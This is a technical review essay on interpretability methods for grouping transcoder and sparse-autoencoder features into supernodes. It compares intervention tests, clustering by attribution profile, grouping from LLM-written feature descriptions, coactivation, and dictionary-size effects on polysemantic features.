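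Most of this drop comes from the choice of fields. For books, steering the book and author groups worked on 66.7% of swaps, using the same two fields every time. Adding the character groups cut this to 5.6%. For states, steering the state and capital groups together worked on 43.6% of swaps. Steering the groups for what the prompt mentions seems to interfere with the swap, even when their labels are right. A failed intervention is therefore poor evidence that the steered features don't belong to their groups.

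Searching for a strength matters less for the labelled groups. It raised their success rate for states from 69.8% to 72.8% after the researchers had picked the best fields for each swap. For random features on products, it raised the rate from 1.5% to 7.6%, which shows that a search can produce some hits even without a relevant concept.

For states, the paper reports a success rate of 4.6% for single random sets, but 0.7% for the best of three sets with a search for the best strength. The best of three can't do worse than the average of three, so the two figures probably come from different scoring rules or different runs. Both are far below the rate for the labelled groups.

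The random sets have as many features as the labelled groups but don't match their influence, while the influence-matched sets have the same total influence but substantially fewer features. A set of unrelated features that matched the labelled groups in both would be a stricter control, but Birardi and Paulo don't report one.

### Suppression is a weak test

The random sets rarely produced the chosen answer, but they usually removed the original one. At the default settings, they removed it in 83.4% of swaps for states, compared with 92.8% for the labelled groups. In the other domains, they removed it more often than the labelled groups did. For books, for example, they removed it in 88.1% of swaps, compared with 64.4% for the labelled groups.

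This weakens the evidence from tests that only suppress a group. In the Michael Jordan experiment, the fall in "basketball" would be more convincing if Ameisen and colleagues had also suppressed the same number of random features in the same layers and found a smaller fall.

The comparison is not quite fair to Ameisen and colleagues, who only reversed features that were already active. Birardi and Paulo's random sets included features amplified by a factor of 20, which could easily disrupt an answer by themselves. Ameisen and colleagues also found that suppressing the Michael Jordan group had little effect on the "sport" group, and general damage would probably have weakened both. Their result is therefore better evidence that the two paths are separate than that the members of either group belong together.

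### Automatic and human groups

Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with human ones only for the Dallas prompt, which has a public graph with 22 features that a person sorted into five groups. Their pipeline sorted 458 features from the same prompt into eight groups. They started from each of the 49 other states and tried to make the model answer "Austin".

| Features amplified | Starting states with a successful swap | Average number of features per attempt |
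|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| The 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The paper's main text calls the last row a random control, but the appendix explains that this row uses the same 22 features as the human groups, with the labels swapped between groups. The researchers amplify only the groups whose names match the chosen fields, so swapping the labels makes them amplify the wrong features from the 22.

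The shuffled condition is therefore more informative than a random one. It used the same pool of features, the same seven combinations and the same search for a strength, but it never worked, so how a person had divided the features among the groups mattered. Influence may explain part of the difference, because the features amplified under shuffled labels had less than a third as much influence as those amplified under the original labels.

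An earlier run of the experiment supports the same conclusion. In that run, the researchers used the pipeline's labels to choose which of the 100 most influential features to amplify, and tried the seven combinations of fields. This worked for 69% of the states, compared with 12% when they amplified all 100 features at once.

This comparison does not show that automatic groups are generally as good as human ones. It covers one target prompt in one domain, and all 49 swaps use the same Dallas features, so they are closer to one test repeated 49 times than to 49 separate tests. The features to suppress always came from the automatic pipeline, even in the rows for human groups. The results for both methods also use the best combination and strength for each state.

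### A passenger passes the test too

Even a perfect intervention result for a group wouldn't show that every member belongs in it, because a feature that contributes nothing to the result can still be in the group.

Suppose three features have edges of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1 to a basketball feature with a threshold of 1, and nothing else feeds it. The numbers are invented. Now add a fourth member and reverse the whole group:

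| Fourth member's edge | Input before | Input after reversal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (it helps) | 3.0 | −3.0 | Basketball feature switches off |
| 0 (passenger) | 2.4 | −2.4 | Basketball feature switches off |
| −0.5 (it opposes the others) | 1.9 | −1.9 | Basketball feature switches off |

The group passes in all three cases, so the published test of the Michael Jordan group would have given much the same result whichever row describes the "synergy" feature.

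The comparison with human groups suggests that passengers could be common. If about four well-chosen features can redirect the model to "Austin" nearly as often as 96.5 automatically chosen ones, many of the automatically chosen features may be unnecessary for the swap. Some could still be useful on the original prompt, where they are active at their natural strength.

Another experiment gives a reason not to assume that a few members always produce a group's effect. In swaps where the target was Facebook, the automatic groups contained 67 features to amplify. Birardi and Paulo got the right answer by amplifying the full set, but never by amplifying only the one, three, five or ten most influential features, at any of four strengths. However, they chose the smaller sets by influence, and ten other members might have been enough. The result shows that influence is a poor way to pick the essential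 members here, but it doesn't identify them.

Interventions sometimes show that a group is wrong as a whole. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the features in the "Kansas" group seem to represent Kansas cities in general. A single mixed feature among dozens of suitable ones would not cause such a visible error.

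Birardi and Paulo's probes are also unlikely to reveal polysemantic features. All the probes for a prompt concern that prompt's topic, so a feature that responds to Texas and to something unrelated would appear to respond only to Texas. They accept this, arguing that such a feature can belong to a group if it has one clear role within the family of prompts under study. Their groups therefore probably contain some polysemantic features, but they don't count them or report results for them separately.

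### The missing test

Researchers would have to intervene on the "synergy" feature separately to find out whether it belongs in the Michael Jordan group. They could reverse only the polysemantic members, then only the other members, and compare both results with a reversal of the whole group. In the invented example where the fourth member helps, the basketball feature's input should fall by 1.2 in the first case, 4.8 in the second, and 6.0 when the whole group is reversed.

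The method nearly forces those direct effects, so the researchers should judge the feature by its effect on the final probability of "basketball". As controls, they would also need single random features from the same layer with similar influence. They should fix the layers and strength of the intervention in advance.

Reversing one member may be too weak a test if the others can make up for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example from the small language model GPT-2. It looked at sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something, and found ten features that each respond to a particular name in that role. Removing one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 logits on average (logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities) and had almost no effect on sentences about other names. Yet the model still chose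 correctly on 98% of prompts with fifteen such features removed.

A feature can therefore contribute to the answer without being necessary for it. If reversing the "synergy" feature alone left "basketball" as the top prediction, the feature might still have contributed. A more sensitive test would measure the change in the probability of "basketball" and would also reverse the feature together with different subsets of the other members. Researchers could try all 16 subsets of a group of four, but they would have to take a sample for a group of 96.

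Nobody appears to have published this test for the polysemantic members of a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues came close when they steered each feature in the "Analytics" group separately, but those features all have closely related meanings, and the purpose was to find out which layers mattered. They may also have measured what the "synergy" feature does by itself, if the Michael Jordan prompt was one of the 20 on which they switched off every feature in turn, but they didn't report those results by supernode.

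*Circuit-Diff* (2026) later adopted Birardi and Paulo's grouping procedure but used an intervention to find the features of interest, which are those whose role in the graph changes when the researchers edit a fact. This comparison could show whether a mixed feature's role changes when the other members' roles do, which would be better evidence that they belong together than a test of the whole group.

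## Can explicit rules decide which features belong?

A fixed rule for membership would stop researchers from picking features that suit the explanation they expect, and would let other people repeat and check the grouping. Birardi and Paulo attempt this with rules that sort features by their responses to related prompts. Other researchers have grouped features by their effects, by the meanings a language model assigns them, and by whether they are active together.

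### Anthropic's attempts at clustering

Ameisen and colleagues tried two ways to group features automatically. One clustered features by their decoder vectors, the directions each feature writes to the residual stream. The other used the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of edge weights between nodes. They report that no automatic method produced the full range of groups their claims needed. They don't say which groups were missing or how close the methods came.

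They don't give reasons either, but some are easy to guess. Decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, so they can't reflect which facet matters on a particular prompt. The three "digital" features would form the same cluster whether the prompt called for an acronym or an explanation of how a camera works. The members of the Michael Jordan supernode also do different jobs, so their outputs need not be the same.

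The adjacency matrix does change with the prompt, but comparisons based on it count only exact shared neighbours. Suppose feature A responds to "digital" and feeds one feature for saying D, while feature B also responds to "digital" but feeds a second, nearly identical feature for saying D. A and B have no target in common, so their outgoing edges have a similarity of zero, even though a person can see that the two targets do the same thing. This problem should get worse as dictionaries grow, because feature splitting produces more near-duplicates.

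### Grouping by effect

*ADAG*, a pipeline from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, avoids this problem by comparing features on the prompt and output tokens, which are the same for every feature. It gives each feature an attribution profile made up of two lists. One list records how much of the feature's activation comes from each prompt token, and the other records how much the feature adds to the logit of each likely output token.

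For a feature with activation m, a prompt token with embedding xᵢ and an output token with logit yⱼ, the entries are

input from token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

effect on output j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

The derivatives measure how much one quantity changes when the other changes slightly. They run through all the layers in between, with the nonlinear parts held fixed, so they include influence that passes through other features. In the example above, A and B would have nearly the same profile, because both get their input from "Digital" and raise the logit of "DAG".

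People usually label a feature from the text around the token where it is active and from the output tokens it directly promotes. Another reason the researchers used profiles is that much of what matters may be further away. To check this, they sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

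To compare two features, *ADAG* calculates the cosine similarity a between their input lists and the cosine similarity c between their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 · max(0, a) · max(0, c) / (max(0, a) + max(0, c))

Setting negative values to zero, which the researchers call clamping, is what separates features with opposing effects. The numbers in this table are invented.

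| Pair of features | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | *ADAG*'s similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, same effects | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Same inputs, opposing effects | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Different inputs, same effects | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

The second pair would still look fairly similar under an ordinary mean because the features get the same input, but with the clamped harmonic mean, one negative value reduces the similarity to zero.

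*ADAG* usually works on a set of prompts. It calculates the similarity of two features on every prompt where both are in the graph, then averages the results. The averages form a matrix S, which it divides into groups by spectral clustering. This method treats the features as a network whose links have the strengths in S. It calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with the total strength of each feature's links. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each feature a position in a space with few dimensions, where strongly linked features lie close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the features into k clusters by position. The researchers choose k by hand.

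The method was tested on questions about state capitals, using neurons instead of transcoder features. The test measured how uneven the cluster sizes were (their standard deviation divided by their mean) and how many pairs within a cluster had opposing effects.

| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 clusters | Opposing pairs, 64 clusters | Unevenness, 64 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ADAG* | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.39 |
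| Ordinary mean, with negative results set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean, without the scaling by D in L | 1.3% | 11.7% | 3.05 |
| K-means directly on the profiles | 14.4% | 10.3% | 4.16 |

The harmonic mean isn't enough by itself. With the same similarity measure but no scaling, 11.7% of pairs oppose each other at 64 clusters. The clusters are also very uneven in size, so a few huge ones probably contain whatever fits nowhere else.

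The measure of opposition counts a pair only if the two features have opposite effects on every output token in the comparison. Two features that push "Austin" in opposite directions but both slightly promote "The" would not count. The score can therefore be 0.0% even when many pairs have opposite effects on the answer itself.

*ADAG* also reports silhouette scores, which compare each feature's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other cluster. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that features are about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. Its method scored 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, which is low but better than k-means on the profiles (−0.06 and 0.02). Many features seem to lie near a boundary, so the rule assigns each of them to one group without strong grounds for choosing it over the next closest.

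Some of the clusters do what their labels suggest. Llama assigned "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as the answer to the question about Dallas. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster that promotes the first word of capital cities made the model answer "Texas". Switching off a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

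Most of the other clusters on this prompt made hardly any difference, including ones labelled "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". These labels appear because *ADAG* clusters neurons over a whole set of prompts. A neuron that mainly helps with questions about Hilo can also be slightly active on the Dallas question, and *ADAG* then shows it there under its Hawaiian label. Someone making supernodes by hand for the Dallas prompt would instead classify the neuron by what it does in that graph.

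In another experiment, a user in a hurry has five pills left over and asks which to take next. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 answers. The researchers clustered the neurons from over 150 variants of this prompt into 20 groups. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised the share of harmful answers to 88%, but also made more answers incoherent.

The labels were less accurate in this experiment. If the label "medication safety deflection" were right, switching off that group should have made the model less careful, but it reduced harmful answers to 0%. Doubling the group's activation raised them to 38%. The researchers think that another group, labeled "urgent medication reminders", handles instruction-following in general. So *ADAG* can find a group with a strong effect and still mislabel what the group does.

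### Grouping by described meaning

Patel and colleagues leave the decision to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It first describes each feature in a few words, based on five texts that strongly activate the feature and on the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, then proposes and names groups.
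2. It assigns the remaining features, in batches of 50, to these groups or to "Ungrouped". It may create a new group, but the instructions say this should be rare.
3. It reviews the result, merges or drops groups, improves names and moves features that are clearly in the wrong place.

In every phase, GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the traced model's three most likely next tokens, but not edges, layers or token positions. Grouping about 585 features costs around 60 cents.

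The rules for membership are in the instructions to GPT-5 mini, which run to several pages. Three of them bear on mixed features:

- Features without a meaningful connection to the prompt or the output stay ungrouped. If a feature is borderline, GPT-5 mini should prefer a plausible group to "Ungrouped".
- A feature that promotes X is never in the same group as a feature that represents X. For example, a feature active on the word "Texas" belongs under "Texas", but one that is active on "in" and promotes "Texas" belongs under "say Texas". Features that suppress X have their own group too.
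- Features for another sense of a word go into a separate group with "(general)" in its name. On the Dallas prompt, one feature responds to "capital" in texts about finance. Its place would be in "capital (general)", apart from the features for capital cities.

The third rule is a compromise between including a feature with an unrelated meaning and leaving it out. Readers can see that the finance feature is active and that it isn't about cities. But the instructions limit the rule to different dictionary senses of the same word, so it covers only a small part of polysemanticity.

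The second rule addresses opposing effects, as *ADAG*'s clamping does, but it relies on the description of what a feature promotes in general. GPT-5 mini therefore cannot detect when a feature that usually promotes a word works against the answer on this prompt.

Another instruction bars GPT-5 mini from creating groups for the beginnings of words, because these concern a token's shape and not its meaning. This rule suits questions about facts but is a poor fit for questions about spelling, such as Anthropic's acronym prompt, where only the first letter of "Digital" matters. The pipeline could still group the three "digital" features by meaning, but the features for saying D would probably have no permitted group.

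Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human ones on their 15 hand-grouped graphs, which include three about Michael Jordan in English, French and Spanish. For every group, a language model wrote a description from its members' descriptions. A judge model then took two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In text detection, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated members of the group. The wrong options came from ungrouped features in the same graph.

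| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The pipeline seems to do much better than people at feature detection, but this test favours groups made from descriptions. If a person puts a "synergy" feature into a Michael Jordan group because of its edges, the judge will probably not recognise it as a member of a group about a basketball player. The person then loses points for including the kind of member that Ameisen and colleagues defend, whether or not the decision was right.

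Text detection would also penalise that decision, since the feature's texts are about synergy. But the human and automatic groups scored about the same on this test. Patel and colleagues conclude only that their groups are as interpretable as human ones. The results support this, but they don't show that the automatic groups have the right members.

A better test is whether the groups contain a step that other evidence suggests the model takes. Patel and colleagues used 100 questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step on 97 questions. For the other three, two of the graphs contained suitable features that the pipeline had missed, and one contained none.

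GPT-5 mini presumably knows that Dallas is in Texas, so it could have supplied the step from its own knowledge. The instructions guard against this by requiring group names to come from the feature descriptions. The researchers also found that switching the groups off made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, including on questions the model had originally got wrong. They report no matched random controls, but the doubling result is still fairly good evidence because random damage to a model rarely makes the correct answer more likely.

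This test can't show whether a single member belongs in a group either. A group passes if its name matches the state or country, and adding two irrelevant members to a "Texas" group wouldn't change its name.

The pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers, which gave 1,885 groups. A language model judged that only 12 of the group names described a step in the calculation. About 65% named surface tokens, such as a digit or the plus sign, and another 29% were about outputting numbers. Yet on 20 of the resulting graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection, so groups can be coherent without explaining how the model adds.

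On 114+405 and 60+90, the pipeline produced groups with names such as "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'". These names may well accurately describe what the features respond to in ordinary text, where a plus sign often follows a number to mean "or more", but the sums contain no years. This suggests that the pipeline went wrong by grouping the features by their general meaning rather than their role in the addition.

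*ADAG* also studied addition, with more success. It clustered neurons using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Among the clusters for 18+24, one was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140, and another when the sum was even. These clusters look like parts of a calculation, although switching off or doubling any one of them left 42 as the top answer. The comparison is imperfect because *ADAG* used a larger model, neurons instead of transcoder features, and far more prompts. Still, we would expect this result if the effects of arithmetic features are clearer than their descriptions.

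Grouping by description is more useful for finding graphs worth a closer look. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had another model rate the results, and reviewed the ten most promising by hand, two of which were interesting. In one, the prompt said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". The graph had several groups about rivers, although the prompt never mentions water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River. A few misplaced features would do little harm here, because a person checks the graph before making any claim about it.

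### Grouping by joint activity

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), Deng and colleagues record sparse autoencoder features on a handful of prompts and group those whose activity rises and falls together. They concentrate on sparsely active features, which makes sense because a feature that is active nearly everywhere would coincide with almost every other feature.

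In their tasks, the model connects a concept to an answer through a relation, such as a country to its capital. Some of the resulting groups represent a concept, such as a particular country, and others represent a relation, such as "capital of". Ablating a group changed the model's output in predictable ways. Amplifying a group for a different country or relation made the model answer as if the prompt were about that one, and combining the two kinds of group made it answer as if both had changed.

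The amplification results are better evidence than the ablations, as with the swap from Texas to California. Deng and colleagues also found that a group of features captures a concept more completely than a single feature does, which agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' reason for using supernodes.

But features that are active together can have different effects. One feature that promotes "Austin" and another that suppresses it could both be active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, and a rule based only on coactivation would group them. *ADAG* would separate them because their outputs differ.

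The result also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Correlation is a common way to measure joint activity, and it is 1 if two features always rise and fall in proportion. Suppose a pure Michael Jordan feature and a mixed feature have these invented activations:

| Text | Pure feature | Mixed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts about Jordan | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Two texts about the weather | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
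| Two texts about synergy | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

On the first four texts, the correlation is exactly 1, and the mixed feature looks like a weaker copy of the pure one. Adding the two texts about synergy lowers the correlation to −0.28, and the features no longer seem to belong together, even though their behaviour on the Jordan texts is the same in both cases.

### One mixed feature under three rules

None of these researchers report what their method does with the "synergy" feature, so its likely place under each rule is inferred from how the methods work. These inferences assume that the feature's activation reaches 8 on "synergy" and 2 on "Michael Jordan", and that the feature promotes "basketball" on the Jordan prompt.

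*ADAG* would probably put the mixed feature in the Michael Jordan group. Suppose a pure Michael Jordan feature gets 3 units of input from "Michael" and 4 from "Jordan", while the mixed feature gets 1 unit, all of it from "Jordan". Their input similarity is 0.8. If the pure feature adds 4 to "basketball" and subtracts 3 from "football", while the mixed feature adds 1 to "basketball" and doesn't affect "football", their output similarity is also 0.8, so the combined similarity is 0.8. The mixed feature's weaker connections don't lower the score, because cosine similarity compares only proportions.

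Most of the feature's output for its other meaning wouldn't affect its profile either. By default, *ADAG* records effects only on the five most likely output tokens, so if the feature also promotes "teamwork" and that word isn't among the five, its profile stays the same.

The result changes if the feature promotes "basketball" and "football" equally. Its output similarity to the pure feature falls to 0.14, and the combined similarity to 0.24. The feature wouldn't fit with the features for naming a sport either, if those get their input from "plays" and "sport". Since *ADAG* must put every feature in a cluster, this one could end up in the Michael Jordan group just because no other cluster is closer.

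If texts about synergy were added to the set of prompts, the mixed feature would become similar to the synergy features and stay similar to the Michael Jordan features. *ADAG* compares two features only on prompts where both are in the graph, so the mixed feature's activity on a synergy text doesn't lower its similarity to features that are absent there. But the mixed feature can be in only one cluster, and which one could depend on the number of clusters and on how many features of each kind there are.

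The pipeline from Patel and colleagues would probably leave the feature ungrouped. The feature's five strongest texts are all likely to be about synergy, so GPT-5 mini would describe it as a synergy feature and find no connection to a question about basketball. The "(general)" rule could apply to a feature for the country of Jordan, but it wouldn't help here because synergy is not another sense of any word in the prompt.

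However, GPT-5 mini is instructed to record names that recur in a polysemantic feature's texts. If Michael Jordan appeared in two of the feature's five strongest texts, the description might mention him, and the feature could then be added to a group because of the preference for plausible groups. Its membership would depend on which texts were among the five strongest, even though its effect on the answer was the same.

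Deng and colleagues' rule would include the feature in the Michael Jordan group if all the prompts were about athletes, but would probably exclude it if enough of them were about synergy.

| Rule | Likely place of the mixed feature | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs and effects (*ADAG*) | Michael Jordan group | A different effect on other sports, or synergy texts in the set |
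| Similar descriptions (Patel and colleagues) | Ungrouped | Texts about Jordan among the five strongest |
| Joint activity (Deng and colleagues) | Michael Jordan group, if the prompts are about athletes | Synergy texts in the set |

The rules give different results because they use different definitions of a group. If a supernode should contain the features that pass information about Jordan to "basketball", the rule in *ADAG* comes closest, and an unrelated meaning is no reason to exclude a feature. If the supernode's name should tell readers what its members are about, the described meaning is the right test, and "synergy" fails it. Grouping by joint activity suits someone looking for features that recur together across a family of prompts, whatever each of them does.

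The published evaluations can't show which definition is best, because each method does well on a measure close to its own rule. *ADAG* computes silhouette scores from the same attribution profiles it clusters, and Patel and colleagues measure feature detection using the same descriptions their pipeline groups. Intervention tests are more neutral, but a group can pass one even if it includes an unrelated feature.

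The rules also leave many decisions to the researchers. *ADAG* uses 64 clusters for capitals, 20 for the question about pills and 256 for addition. With fewer clusters, a mixed feature is more likely to share one with the Michael Jordan features, and with more clusters it may get its own. Patel and colleagues made equivalent choices when they worded their instructions. These choices are easier to inspect than a person's clicks in an interface, and because they apply to all features at once, it is harder to use them to favour a particular feature.

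Researchers could also use the disagreement between the two methods. If grouping by effect puts a feature in the Michael Jordan group but grouping by description leaves it ungrouped, the feature is probably either polysemantic or badly described. Running both methods on the same graph would give a short list of such features, and a person could examine each one or intervene on it separately.

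## Would better features make grouping unnecessary?

When explicit rules conflict about where a mixed feature belongs, the problem may be the feature itself. On this view, supernodes compensate for defects in today's transcoders, which split some concepts across too many features and combine others in a single feature. A transcoder that learned one clean feature per concept would make grouping unnecessary. The opposing view is that anyone explaining a model has to choose a level of detail, so researchers would have to group even perfect features.

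Ameisen and colleagues describe supernodes as an ad hoc way of working around features at the wrong level of abstraction, which suggests that better features could make grouping unnecessary. But they also expect people to want different levels of abstraction at different times, which no fixed list of features can provide.

### Why one graph contains so many similar features

Feature splitting is one reason to group features. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one firing on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text. Someone who wants to show that a model recognises base64 would have to group the three.

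A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. This feature stays off on a prompt about New York, so a supernode for US cities would have to include the New York feature instead.

Both problems can come from the pressure to use few features at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each one needs two active features, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, each coloured shape needs only one, such as "blue square". The nine features contain no more information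 than the six, but they score better on the training objective because fewer are active at once.

The graph for a prompt about a blue square would then contain a feature that shares colour with the "blue circle" feature and shape with the "red square" feature. Which of the two it resembles depends on whether colour or shape matters for the answer.

### What a cross-layer transcoder already merges

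Splitting doesn't explain why the same feature seems to recur in layer after layer. Ameisen and colleagues suggest another cause. In many models, including their 18-layer one, the residual stream's vectors grow rapidly from layer to layer, and the model divides the stream by its overall size before each layer reads it. Suppose "Copenhagen" accounts for 10 units in a stream of size 20. If the stream grows to 80 and nothing is added to the 10, the share falls from a half to an eighth. Later layers therefore have to write the information again to keep it legible.

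When a computation repeats across layers, transcoders trained separately for each layer need a new feature for each repetition, and all of these features appear in the graph. This may be why the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains seven Copenhagen features in a row. A single cross-layer feature can replace the sequence. On this prompt, the average path from the input to the answer has 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

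The cross-layer transcoder therefore does some of the grouping during training, which makes the graph easier to trace. On the "telephone" prompt, the replacement score is 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, although the completeness score hardly changes (0.80 and 0.78).

Nobody can undo the merge by inspecting the features inside a supernode, so any real chain in the original model stays hidden.

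It is less clear whether per-layer transcoders are more faithful in general. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the replacement models and the original, both types of replacement model matched the direction of the original's changes about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest per-layer transcoders the errors then built up slightly faster. The Copenhagen example is a good reason to doubt that a short path shows how many steps the model took, but it only weakly supports choosing per-layer transcoders.

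### Mixed features as a result of small dictionaries

Merging repeated features does nothing about a feature that responds to both "synergy" and "Michael Jordan". The most optimistic account of such features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representation of a text x from a fixed set of basic concepts, which they call atoms:

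f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction of atom i, and zᵢ(x) is how strongly it is present. Only a few atoms are present in any one text. A dictionary with room for m features, where m is smaller than M, can't hold them all. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it still learns atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to be among the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more atoms, starting with the common ones. The conditions matter, because the proof also requires the dictionary to use the right number of active features.

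A dictionary that is too small blends atoms that tend to occur together. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, for example, Peng and colleagues found one that responds to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to questions about the Transformers franchise. A dictionary of 131,072 features had separate features for these.

The theory also explains splitting. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one feature learns mostly "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general "pet" feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn each atom as a separate feature.

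Peng and colleagues found this pattern in features for words that begin with A. The table shows how often the general "a" feature fired on inputs with four different beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" have absorbed most of those cases. The dip went away when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest one. So a strict limit on active features may cause more splitting than dictionary size does.

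The tests of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across dictionaries trained on different data. Principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, mostly gave match rates close to 0%.

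A match only requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, though, which is a fairly loose standard. An equal blend of two atoms at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so a "pet and dog" feature could count as a match for "pet". When the researchers matched features by when they fire instead of by their directions, 60% of features in one model and 66% in the other still had matches throughout, so the result doesn't depend on directions alone.

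The account fits "transform" better than it fits "synergy". The senses of "transform" share a word, and some of them often appear in the same texts, but there is no obvious reason why synergy and Michael Jordan would go together. A larger dictionary alone may not solve the problem either. The "synergy" feature probably comes from the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features over 17 layers, or nearly 590,000 per layer. That per-layer count is more than four times the size of the largest dictionary in the embedding study.

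Peng and colleagues could reply that the transcoder allows too few active features. They predict this about Anthropic's earlier autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose features for neighbouring places in San Francisco point in similar directions. Nobody seems to have tested whether allowing more active features would give "synergy" and Michael Jordan separate features. A transcoder also has to describe what a model does at every token, which could require far more features than describing one vector per text.

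### A penalty on features made of other features

Instead of training a larger dictionary, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changed the training objective. He trained a second, much smaller autoencoder alongside the main one. Its task is to rebuild each of the main dictionary's directions from a few shared parts. If it succeeds for feature i, the main autoencoder pays a penalty:

pᵢ = exp(−eᵢ / σ²)

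where eᵢ is the squared error of the rebuilt direction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls off. With σ² = 1, an error of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.90, and an error of 0.8 gives 0.45. Features that are easy to assemble from parts therefore cost more.

The main test used GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 features in the main dictionary and 1,800 parts in the small one. Levinson compared the result with an autoencoder trained in the same way without the penalty. The penalty reduced the average association between pairs of features, meaning how much more or less often than chance they fire together, by 7.5%. He chose the settings partly for this result, so the figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat. In a separate test, a language model used feature descriptions to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but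 only 51.6% of matched features scored higher, so the typical feature hardly changed.

The clearest example is the word "too". Without the penalty, one feature covered both "too hot" and "me too", but with it, each sense had its own feature. Similarly, one feature for "let" became three, covering suggestions such as "let's go", changes of topic such as "let me now turn to", and giving permission.

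This separation looks like what a reader of attribution graphs would want, but only one of the five new features for the two words had a higher description score than the mixed feature it came from, and the gain was just 0.005. The mixed "too" feature scored 0.727, while the features for "too hot" and "me too" scored 0.681 and 0.174. A narrower feature can be harder to describe because the description has to capture the difference between the senses as well as the word.

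The penalty that made the features cleaner also raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Inserting the autoencoder into the model raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% without the penalty. In an attribution graph, a larger reconstruction error would mean that error nodes carry more of the influence. A penalty more than three times as strong made the reconstruction even worse and increased the association between features. On the larger model Gemma 2 9B, Levinson reports that the description scores improved by 8.6%, but he calls this result only directional because he hadn't fully trained the autoencoders when he compared them.

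The penalty may miss a feature like "synergy". The small autoencoder can learn only 1,800 parts, so it learns directions that many features share. If only one or two features involve synergy or Michael Jordan, it is unlikely to learn a part for either, and the blend would look irreducible. The method should work better on blends of concepts that appear in many features.

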